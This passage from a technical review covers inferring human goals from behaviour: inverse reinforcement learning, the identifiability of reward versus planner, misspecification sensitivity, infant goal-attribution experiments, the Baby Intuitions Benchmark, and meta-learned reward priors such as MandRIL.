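Other measures of simplicity work no better. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still scores well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. If we look only for the simplest reward function, we get one that is zero everywhere, and if we look only for the simplest planner, we get the greedy one. We could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but a mixture of degenerate pairs, using one in some situations and another in the rest, can satisfy that rule.

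In physics, the choice between two theories that make the same predictions has no practical effect. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, but a machine will act differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter on the post gives the example of a system that treats people's avoidance of heroin as a mistake, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

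### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward, the planner or both that it can't deduce from behaviour. People must already have some, because they routinely judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and they often agree on these judgements.

Even if we could read a person's thoughts, we would need further assumptions to infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see whether she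 estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But we would need further assumptions to identify which parts of the procedure represent cards, confidence and winning.

A common normative assumption is that people come fairly close to getting what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) quantifies this with ε, the most reward a demonstrator could be losing through mistakes. The learner keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator loses no more than ε. The method can recover the reward functions that would explain an ideal demonstrator's behaviour if the real demonstrators are close to ideal or together cover enough of the possible situations.

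In the café, the woman loses 2 a day under the anti-greedy explanation, 1 under the evening habit, 1 under the reversed habit, and nothing under the greedy and indifferent ones. Setting ε to 1 rules out only the anti-greedy explanation. Setting it to 0.5 also rules out the reversed habit, but it rules out the evening habit too, which is the most plausible of the five. The assumption works better when mistakes are rare. If she were wrong about one order in ten under the evening habit, she would be wrong about nine in ten under the reversed habit, and a wide range of values for ε would separate the two.

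### Learning a person's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead of having a designer specify it. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always seeks out the worst result is also consistent, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one method, they gave the network the person's rewards for some of the tasks. The network learned the planner from those tasks and used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

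The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards; one of them anticipated this bias in its later choices and the other didn't. A fourth looked only a few steps ahead, a fifth overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and a sixth underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid, and the method with known rewards was told the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns below average the published scores for each group of six.

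| Method | All 12 | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Learn the planner from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume an optimal person, exact planner | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

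Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of the gain came from handling noise. A researcher who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose the matching fixed assumption, would have averaged 85.7. Learning the biases from a near-optimal starting point averaged only 86.4. Learning from tasks with known rewards averaged 89.5, but it required 7,000 tasks in which somebody already knew what the person wanted.

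The network was also a poor planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning algorithm that assumed the demonstrator was optimal, the score for demonstrators without noise rose to 95.8, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the biases was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. Better networks than those of 2019 might reduce that loss.

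The random start gives the clearest evidence for Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. This version did not assume that the person was competent, and the rewards it inferred were almost useless, yet it predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. A developer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful about the goal.

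No real people took part, and a person may well have different biases in different tasks. The near-optimality assumption was also fairly crude. Shah told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that starting from an optimal planner was simply the first approach he thought of. Filan suggested obtaining tasks with known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. If someone prefers a ticket to nothing and values prospects by their expected worth, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one. This is practical, but it also relies on assumptions about what she wants and how she reasons.

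### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how easily small errors in that model cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality (2021)* found that inference suffered greatly when the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality but the simulated person had some other, systematic bias. The learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias and was wrong only about its strength. For example, knowing that a driver was short-sighted helped even when the learner was wrong about how her short-sightedness worked.

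Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are safe in the limit of unlimited data. A learner that assumes the person is perfectly optimal has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can tolerate more error. It will find a reward function that gives the right optimal behaviour, whatever the exact probabilities of the person's choices, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. The learner can also have the wrong value of β. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a person with a systematic bias, like the woman who orders coffee in the evening out of habit, because she takes a worse action more often than the best one.

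Small errors in a learner's other assumptions can be surprisingly harmful. One such assumption is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future. Suppose a reward function gives +900 for entering a café and −1,000 for leaving one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later penalty is worth −900 on entry, so the two rewards cancel out and don't affect behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.90 therefore can't tell whether they are part of the person's reward function. If her actual discount factor is 0.91, the penalty is worth −910 on entry, and the two rewards add up to −10 per visit. When coffee is worth 5 to her, the learner could return a reward function that would lead a helper to keep her out of the café.

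*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct discount doesn't guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what the two researchers expected in 2022. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the functions rank all policies identically and never exceeds 1. If the assumed discount is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, so the inferred and true rewards may be almost unrelated. The same holds for errors about what each action leads to.

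Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. If someone slightly prefers coffee and orders it 50.5% of the time, a learner that estimates 49.5% infers the opposite preference. This distance measure ignores how much she cares, so it counts the mistake as severe, although bringing her the wrong drink would hardly matter.

These are worst-case results, so a single contrived reward function is enough to break a guarantee. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found that small errors in the model of the person can be catastrophic in principle, but they identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and a mathematical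 property that nobody has shown to be typical. They accept, though, that ruling out strange reward functions in advance could restore some of the lost guarantees, provided that the true one is not ruled out.

### A prior over wants and weaknesses

A useful prior therefore has to cover both what people tend to want and how they tend to make mistakes in choosing it. Suppose an observer in the café assigns a probability of 0.6 to the woman wanting coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, 0.1 to her wanting coffee both times, and 0.3 to her wanting tea in the morning. The observer also assigns a probability of 0.8 to her picking the drink she wants both times, and 0.2 to her picking the drink she wants in the morning but repeating that order in the evening.

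She orders coffee twice. If she wants tea in the evening, only the habit explains both orders, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If she wants coffee both times, either planner explains them, so the probability is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Neither planner explains them if she wants tea in the morning. The observer now believes with probability 0.12 / 0.22, or about 0.55, that she wants tea in the evening, and another year of the same orders will not change that probability.

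But a day when she misses her morning visit could settle the question. She would have no order to repeat, so we can expect her to choose the drink she wants, and one order of tea that evening would be enough. This new situation can remove the ambiguity only because the observer has limited the possible planners. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes this approach to people's planning, and looks for the environments that reveal the most about limits such as how far ahead they think. If the observer allowed every possible planner, no observation could remove the ambiguity. Even the missed morning would reveal nothing about her wants, because whatever she values, some planner would order tea on such evenings.

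## Do infants expect certain goals, and do machines given those expectations do better?

Psychologists have looked for such priors in infants, who have had little time to learn what people want or how they get it. Infants can't answer questions, so most of the evidence comes from how long they look at things.

### Looking time

In a typical experiment, an infant watches the same kind of event several times, such as a hand reaching for a ball, and then sees two new events, one that looks similar but doesn't fit the goal behind the earlier events and one that looks different but does. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so if they look longer at the event that doesn't fit the goal, they had probably worked out the goal. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) explains that this design guards against simpler explanations, because an infant who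 noticed only visible changes would be more surprised by the event that looks different.

The differences in looking time are usually a few seconds, and infants vary a lot. In one experiment, three-month-olds looked at one event for an average of 13.2 seconds and at the other for 9.5, with standard deviations above 15 seconds. Such results describe groups and are weak evidence about any single infant. Equal looking times are even harder to interpret, because the infants may have had no expectation, considered two goals equally likely, or been too distracted by something new on the screen to show what they expected.

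### Objects, efficient routes and effort

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants between five and nine months old a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, for the bear, than when it reached right, for the ball. They seem to have expected the person to want the ball, wherever it was. But five-month-olds did not expect a mechanical claw to keep reaching for the same toy, as Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) note in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*.

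The reaches that Woodward first showed infants fit two goals equally well, to get the ball or to reach to the left. Seeing more of these reaches can't change the odds between the two goals, so the infants' expectations after the toys switch sides are a fairly direct measure of their prior.

Infants also have expectations about how people pursue their goals. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. They then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump, now unnecessary, than when it went straight across. Liu and Spelke later found a similar expectation in six-month-olds. This expectation corresponds to the previous section's assumption about the planner, that people come fairly close to getting what they want.

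An observer who expects efficient behaviour can also learn how much someone wants a thing, by watching what they will do to get it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants make this inference. In their model, an agent chooses between actions by comparing their utilities:

utility = reward of the goal − cost of the action

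In the first experiment, a cartoon agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium one. For a second character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Suppose jumping the barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. An agent that jumps only when the reward exceeds the effort must value the first character between 1 and 2, and the second between 2 and 3. If it stands on flat ground between them, both take the same effort to reach, so we can expect it to go to the second. The full model allows for noisy choices, so the observer infers a probability distribution over the rewards instead of strict limits.

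The infants' looking times fit this reasoning, since they looked longer when the agent went to the character it had made less effort to reach. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ramps of different steepness, which ruled out the distance and speed of travel as explanations, and with gaps of different widths, which ruled out height. Across all three experiments and 80 infants, the infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the agent chose the less valued character and 21.6 seconds when it chose the more valued one (p < 0.001). The agent accepted and refused each character equally often, so the infants couldn't have judged its preference by counting its choices. The researchers also tried simpler models that tracked only costs, only rewards, or particular visible cues. Only the model with both general costs and general rewards accounted for all the results, including those of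 several earlier studies.

The experiments covered only physical effort. Whether infants also consider risk or the mental effort of planning is still unknown.

### Innate or learned?

A ten-month-old has been watching people for most of a year, so these results don't show that the expectations are innate. Infants may instead first learn about goals through their own actions. Three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things, look equally long at both events in Woodward's test. But if they first wear Velcro-covered "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys, they look longer when the hand switches to the other toy.

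Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, explain the effect differently, arguing that the mittens also teach infants that touching an object makes it move. The effect appears only when the person they watch also wears mittens and reaches for the toys from the infants' training. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) found that three-month-olds who had no training and could not yet reach for anything themselves expected a person to reach directly for a ball if her touch made it light up, but not if her hand stopped short and the ball lit up anyway.

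Woo and colleagues suspected that three-month-olds already think of reaching as having a goal, but don't expect either an object or a place in particular. They tested this by varying what the infants saw first. The table shows how long the infants looked on average, in seconds, when the actor then reached for a new object or to a new place.

| What the infants saw first | New object | New place |
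|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reaches for two objects in one place | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| The same, but the actor later sits elsewhere | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| A hand falling limply on one object in two places | 11.4 | 11.6 |

The experiment in the first row repeated Woodward's design, in which the evidence is ambiguous, and the infants showed no preference for either explanation. In the next three rows the evidence was clear, and the infants learned an object goal or a place goal after no more than 14 reaches. In the fourth row, the actor's new position changed the arm's path to both toys, which shows that the infants had learned the place and not just the path. In the last row the actor looked away and let his hand drop, and the infants drew no conclusion about what he wanted.

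This is what we would expect from a learner that starts with even odds on objects and places. But the study was small, with 20 to 24 infants in each experiment, and the difference between the first two rows was only just significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also ran the first experiment in a laboratory and the others over video calls. The limp hand differed from a normal reach in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

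If the result holds, infants have the idea that actions have goals before they expect reaching to be for objects. Woo and colleagues think children probably learn what reaching is for from experience, just as they learn that walking is usually aimed at places. The more general idea that actions have goals could be innate, but three-month-olds may also have learned it, since they have already seen many people act on purpose.

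Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on several of these studies, argues that infants are born with "core knowledge", a few separate systems of abstract concepts, one of which deals with agents. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, contrast her account with two others. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues hold that infants reason about what agents believe and want. Woodward holds that infants' understanding of agents builds up from separate achievements rooted in their own actions.

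Even researchers who accept that a prior over goals is innate can disagree about which kinds of goal it covers. Spelke doubts that infants understand social goals, such as helping, before about ten months. Younger infants do prefer helpful characters, but she suggests they may just like characters who imitate others, since someone who pushes a climber uphill also moves like the climber. Her critics cite experiments in which infants as young as six months preferred the character who pushed the climber over one who climbed the hill in exactly the same way but alone.

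### Testing infants and machines on the same films

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark so that infants and machines could take the same tests. Its silent films show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. The viewer watches eight films of an agent behaving consistently, then a test film with an expected or unexpected ending. Researchers measure surprise by how long infants look and, for machines, usually by the size of the error in predicting what happens next.

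Stojnić and colleagues gave six of these tasks to 11-month-olds over video calls. Their main study tested 58 infants, with 47 to 49 taking each task. The infants passed two of the six. They looked longer when the agent went to a different object after the objects had swapped places (p = 0.049), and when it took a familiar detour that was no longer necessary (p = 0.008). An earlier study of 26 infants found the same two effects.

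The other four tasks produced no significant difference. The infants did not clearly expect different agents to want different objects, or an agent to settle for its second choice when walls surrounded its first. They also showed no surprise when an agent fetched a key it no longer needed. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have known more than these tasks could measure. For example, the infants had never handled such a key, and a new agent may have held their attention because it was new.

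In the fourth of these tasks, an agent had taken pointless detours from the start. The infants did not look significantly longer when it took another detour (p = 0.119), and their response did not differ significantly from that to a previously efficient agent (p = 0.484). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has been inefficient. This is weak evidence, because two results can fail to differ significantly when both are noisy.

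The researchers then tested three neural networks trained on thousands of films from the same grid world. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame. The training films included the elements of the test, such as agents with consistent preferences, but never in the same combination. In the task with the swapped objects, one network predicted that the agent would return to the same place, and the other two made no clear prediction. All three predicted that an efficient agent would stay efficient.

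Stojnić and colleagues also measured how much each network's pattern of surprise across all six tasks differed from the infants'. The networks' errors ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a hypothetical viewer surprised by nothing would have scored 0.143. This comparison slightly favors the hypothetical viewer, since the infants showed no clear surprise in four of the tasks.

### A model with goals built in

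Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, instead wrote the expectations into a model by hand. "Hierarchical" means that the model has priors about the agent as well as about its goal in a particular film. Each agent has preferences, which are its probabilities of choosing each object, and an efficiency β, which works like the β in the Boltzmann model. Both carry over from one film to the next, so the model can learn them from the agent's earlier films.

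The prior on preferences is flat, which with two objects is equivalent to starting with one observed choice of each. After eight films in which the agent chooses the ball, the probability that it will choose the ball again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent then goes to the bear, the model's probability for the bear rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a change of about 0.9. If the agent goes to the ball, the change is about 0.1. The model classifies changes above roughly 0.5 as implausible.

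It applies the same test to efficiency. The prior allows five values of β and mildly favours efficient agents, but if an agent keeps taking detours, the model's estimate of β soon falls and further detours are no longer surprising. If walls surround an object, the model removes that object from the possible goals and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The model also measures how poorly it can explain the agent's movements overall.

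The table shows how often each system rated the plausible film above the implausible one. Guessing would give 50%. The networks are of the same three types that Stojnić and colleagues compared with infants.

| What a viewer should expect | 11-month-olds | Simple move predictor | Recurrent move predictor | Frame predictor | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants the same object after a swap | Passed | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
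| An efficient agent drops a needless detour | Passed | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Different agents may want different objects | No clear result | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| An agent settles for what it can reach | No clear result | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| An agent fetches a key only if it needs one | No clear result | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |
| An inefficient agent may stay inefficient | No clear result | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |

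The Bayesian model scored close to 100% even on tasks the infants didn't pass. The benchmark takes its correct answers from earlier research, so a high score shows that a system can do the tasks but doesn't show that it thinks like an 11-month-old.

### Did the model succeed because its designers knew the tasks?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew the tasks when they built the model, and much of what they gave it had nothing to do with goals. It read the position and identity of every shape from data files, while the networks had to work from video. It also had a precise description of the grid's rules, including the penalty for each move and what the key does. Its rule about inaccessible objects closely matches one of the tasks. To set the thresholds for surprise, they generated 220 episodes like those in the test, including implausible ones, and adjusted one threshold by hand, whereas the networks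 had trained only on plausible behaviour.

These advantages probably explain some of the gap in scores. But the networks scored between 93% and 99% on needless detours, using the same kind of video, so they could evidently keep track of the agent and the walls. When the objects changed places, the simple move predictor scored 26.3%, which is far enough below chance to show that its predictions were fairly consistently wrong rather than random. It had learned that agents return to places, a mistake that a prior limiting goals to objects corrects.

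The built-in assumption of efficient movement was unnecessary on the detour task. The networks had seen plenty of efficient movement in training and did about as well as the model that assumed it from the start. Measuring how much each assumption contributes would require removing them one at a time, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left for later work.

The assumption about objects also limits what the model can learn. Its candidate goals are all objects, so it gives zero probability to the goal of reaching a particular place. If an agent kept going to the left-hand corner regardless of what was there, the model would infer that the agent had no strong preference. Three-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study learned a goal of this kind within 14 reaches.

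Better networks have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues report that a network using attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, scored 82.1% on the swapped objects and 89.8% on the inaccessible ones. They also wrote eight new tasks about social behaviour, such as helping, hindering and acting on a false belief. Their own attention-based network outperformed the three older networks on the original benchmark but did poorly on the new tasks. They did not test the Bayesian model on the new tasks because it follows only one agent at a time and needs knowledge specific to each task. Its designers acknowledge that such models take more work to build, and that the work increases as environments and goals become more realistic.

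### Adding a single concept

A cleaner test of a built-in expectation compares two learners that differ only in whether they have it. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, did this with the distinction between animate and inanimate things. In their picture sequences, an actor approaches one of two objects, the objects swap places, and a network predicts whether the actor will go left or right. People and animals always followed the object to its new place, while inanimate actors such as suitcases always went back to the same side.

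Both networks received short descriptions of each picture, such as "cake, bag, girl" for one and "cake, bag, animate girl" for the other. The second network had to learn from the examples what "animate" implied. With 320 training examples, it reached 100% accuracy on new objects, compared with about 80% for the network without the label. Four times as much data raised the unlabelled network's accuracy only to 87%. In a version that introduced new actors and showed each actor's behaviour once before the question, the network with the label scored 100% and the one without it scored 65%.

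The label helped so much partly because the researchers had made the answer depend only on animacy. In another experiment, the label was even more informative because it included the actor's goal, as in "girl with goal cake", and the network had to predict which object the girl would approach.

A third experiment is more informative because both networks received the same pictures. Two extra frames showed whether the actor could move by itself. One network first learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from 320 examples, then learned the prediction task from 640 more, with nearly perfect results. The other learned everything at once and reached about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with twice as many and 85% with the largest set. Learning the concept first therefore greatly reduced the data needed, but this depended on the researchers knowing in advance which concept would be useful.

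### Vision-language models

Treger and Ullman also tested eight vision-language models, general-purpose systems that accept images as well as text. These models had no explicit concept of goals built in and weren't trained for the task. The researchers showed the models 200 short videos in which either a person or animal approached an object, or a pendulum knocked something like a ball towards one. The objects then swapped places, and the model chose between two pictures of what would happen next. Two hundred adults did the same test, each watching one video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

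| | People and animals (follow the object) | Pushed things (repeat the path) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |

A model can do well in one column by always giving the same kind of answer, so we have to read the two columns together. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted 94% of the time that pushed things would repeat their path, but it also predicted this 63% of the time for people and animals. GPT-5.2 tended to give the opposite answer. Only Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scores in both columns that did not differ significantly from the adults'.

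The test is simple, and its correct answers are partly a convention, since a quarter of the adults disagreed with them about people and animals. It still shows that a system can acquire something like the infants' expectation from general training. But that training takes an enormous amount of data. Treger and Ullman mention training sets of trillions of words and billions of captioned images, while infants pass a similar test before they are a year old. Developers have released newer models since, so the low scores in the table are poor evidence of what the best systems now lack.

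### Goals as small programs

In all these tests the goal is a single object or place, but many human goals are more complicated. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) represents goals as short programs that score a record of what happened. Participants invented goals for a video game in which the player launches a ball at bins, boxes, portals and conveyor belts. One participant wanted to land the ball in a basket for 10 points, with 2 more for breaking a box. The program for this goal checks whether the ball is in the basket at the end and whether a box broke at any time. Other programs can require events in a certain order.

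The researchers collected 394 goals, and participants recorded at least six attempts at each. A language model translated each description into a program, which the researchers then checked and corrected.

To infer a goal from the attempts, the method first calculates the score that each of the 36,000 possible shots (100 levels of power times 360 angles) would earn under each candidate goal. It then shares some of each shot's score with neighbouring shots, because a player who narrowly misses was probably aiming for something close by. Next it turns the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann model. Finally it multiplies the probabilities of the player's actual shots and picks the goal with the highest result. If most of the shots land in the basket, a goal that rewards only broken boxes gets a low probability, because a player with that goal would have hit the basket only by accident.

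In every version of the game, the method chose the right goal from between two and eight candidates well above chance, but it made many mistakes. One likely reason is that it assumes people are trying to score as highly as they can, while some participants may have been showing a range of outcomes. The task was much easier than inferring a goal from scratch, because the correct program was always among the candidates.

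The method treats all candidate programs as equally likely, so they supply a set of possible goals without any expectations about which are common. The set is large because a few simple conditions can combine in many ways, but Davidson and colleagues accepted only goals with an objective score, which excludes goals such as making the ball's path look elegant. They propose learning a prior from the goals people invented and using it to generate candidate programs instead of choosing from a list.

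## Can a prior over goals be learned from earlier tasks?

Davidson and colleagues' proposal to learn a prior from the goals people invent has precedents in robotics, where designers can rarely list everything a person might want. A household robot that has seen people fetch cups, carry vases and walk around the furniture should need fewer demonstrations to learn where the books go. Researchers use the term *meta-learning* for training on many tasks so that the learner needs little data for a new one.

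### Learning where to start

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called MandRIL, which trains a neural network to turn images into rewards. It uses *maximum-entropy IRL*, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

R(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible path. The learner searches for rewards that make the demonstrated paths probable, so its *loss*, the number it minimizes, is −log P(demonstration).

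To reduce the loss, the learner compares how often the demonstrator visits each place with the frequency predicted by its current reward estimates. Suppose a walker can cross a park or follow the road, and the learner starts with a reward of 0 for each. It predicts that she will take each route with probability 0.5, then observes her crossing the park. The park received 1 visit instead of the expected 0.5, and the road received 0 instead of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the learner raises the park's reward to 0.5 and lowers the road's to −0.5. It now predicts that she will cross the park with probability 0.73.

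This works badly for a large network with one demonstration, because the network can fit a single path in countless ways and most of them are useless anywhere else. MandRIL therefore uses earlier tasks to find starting weights from which a few demonstrations teach the right lesson. It repeats two steps:

1. In the inner step, it takes a few demonstrations of one earlier task and adjusts the starting weights θ to fit them: φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on those demonstrations and α is the step size.
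2. In the outer step, it measures the loss of the adjusted weights φ on other demonstrations of the same task, then changes θ so that the inner step would have led to a lower loss.

On a new task, MandRIL performs only the inner step, repeating it up to 20 times. Ordinary pretraining has no inner step. It trains one set of weights to fit all the earlier tasks as well as possible, and adapts them only when the new task arrives.

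The starting weights act as a prior because a few small steps can't move the network far. Suppose the penalty for walking on grass is 2 under the starting weights and would be 10 if learned from the new demonstrations alone, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The estimate is 5.9 after three steps and 9.9 after 20. If the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, stopping early gives exactly the most probable weights given the demonstrations and a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) centred on the starting point. Fewer or smaller steps correspond to a narrower prior. Xu and colleagues take this result from work by Erin Grant and colleagues, and acknowledge that it is only a coarse approximation for deep networks.

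### Five demonstrations in a simulated house

The main test took place in simulated houses. Some tasks required the agent to go to an object or room, and others to pick something up and take it elsewhere. The reward network received first-person views with every object already labelled by type. The researchers trained MandRIL on 1,004 tasks, then tested it on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in houses not used in training, with five demonstrations of each. The table shows how often the best behaviour under the inferred reward completed the task, as a percentage averaged over three training runs.

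| Method | Same houses: carry | Same houses: navigate | Same houses: all | New houses: carry | New houses: navigate | New houses: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrator's actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 89.9 | 76.5 |
| IRL after ordinary pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 89.7 | 73.3 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 56.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 |
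| MandRIL before the demonstrations | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 34.6 | 25.3 |

MandRIL beat IRL from scratch by 8 to 10 points on carrying tasks and by 1 to 3 on navigation, where IRL from scratch already succeeded nearly nine times in ten. The published totals put MandRIL's overall lead at 12 points in the same houses and 6 in new ones, but its totals don't match its results for the two task types. In every other row of the table, the total is close to an average of those two results, weighted by the number of tasks of each type. The same weights would give MandRIL about 72% in the same houses and 80% in new ones, which cuts its lead to roughly 6 and 3 points. The separate results are therefore safer to rely on than the totals.

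Ordinary pretraining gave worse results than no pretraining, an effect called *negative transfer*. The same thing happened in SpriteWorld, a simpler test whose design suggests a reason. Each SpriteWorld task is a picture of a small map with three characters or buildings from the game StarCraft. One is the destination and the other two are obstacles, and crossing grass is penalized more than crossing dirt. If the destination is chosen at random, any given character or building will be an obstacle in about two thirds of the tasks where it appears. Rewards that fit all the tasks on average will therefore penalize all of them, including the next destination. MandRIL is less affected by such conflicts because it evaluates its starting weights only after they have adapted to the task.

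The starting weights were of little use by themselves. Before the demonstrations, MandRIL completed only 21% of the tasks in the same houses and 25% in new ones. This makes sense if the weights represent the centre of a prior. A robot that has learned that people sometimes want the cup and sometimes the vase still needs to infer which one this person wants.

In SpriteWorld, the demonstrations showed one arrangement of the objects and the test used another. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did better than the other methods, even with objects it had not trained on. With 20 or more, training from scratch caught up, as expected once the evidence outweighs the prior. Two other forms of meta-learning, in which a network takes the demonstrations as input and outputs rewards directly, did well on the demonstrated arrangement but poorly on the new one.

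MandRIL requires the result of every action to be known in advance, which is a practical limitation for robots. In both tests, it could calculate these results exactly because the houses and maps were grids.

### Sharing an average

A simpler way to use earlier tasks is to assume that their rewards resemble one another. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave each task i its own reward weights θᵢ and added a penalty for straying from the average θ̄ of all the tasks:

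loss = −log P(demonstrations of task i) + (λ/2) × ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

This is also a Gaussian prior, but here the designer sets its strength directly through λ. Earlier researchers had used a fully Bayesian method, with a prior over the shared prior itself, but the calculation was impractical even for moderately sized problems.

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty in a nine-by-nine grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated agent was rewarded for silver, another for gold, and a third for both, but all three had the same rewards for dirt, grass and lava. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two agents and between 1 and 100 from the remaining agent. With two demonstrations from the remaining agent, it found near-optimal behaviour for that agent in all five runs. Without the other agents' demonstrations, it needed at least 50 even in its best run. Pooling all the demonstrations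 as if they came from one agent worked for the agent rewarded for both metals, but failed for the other two.

Saving about 48 demonstrations required 2,000 from other agents. This is worthwhile if the 2,000 already exist or if many new tasks will use them, but someone who had to collect them would need to save 48 demonstrations on each of more than 40 new tasks to make up for them. With no demonstrations from the third agent, the method failed for both agents who liked only one metal, much as MandRIL did before adaptation.

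The strength of the prior, λ, also mattered. With few demonstrations, results were best at λ = 0.1 and varied widely between runs at λ = 0.01 and λ = 1. The variation at λ = 1 probably arose because the learner depended too much on which demonstrations it saw from the other agents. All three settings gave near-optimal behaviour after 20 demonstrations, so a poor choice of λ reduced the saving in demonstrations but did not eliminate it.

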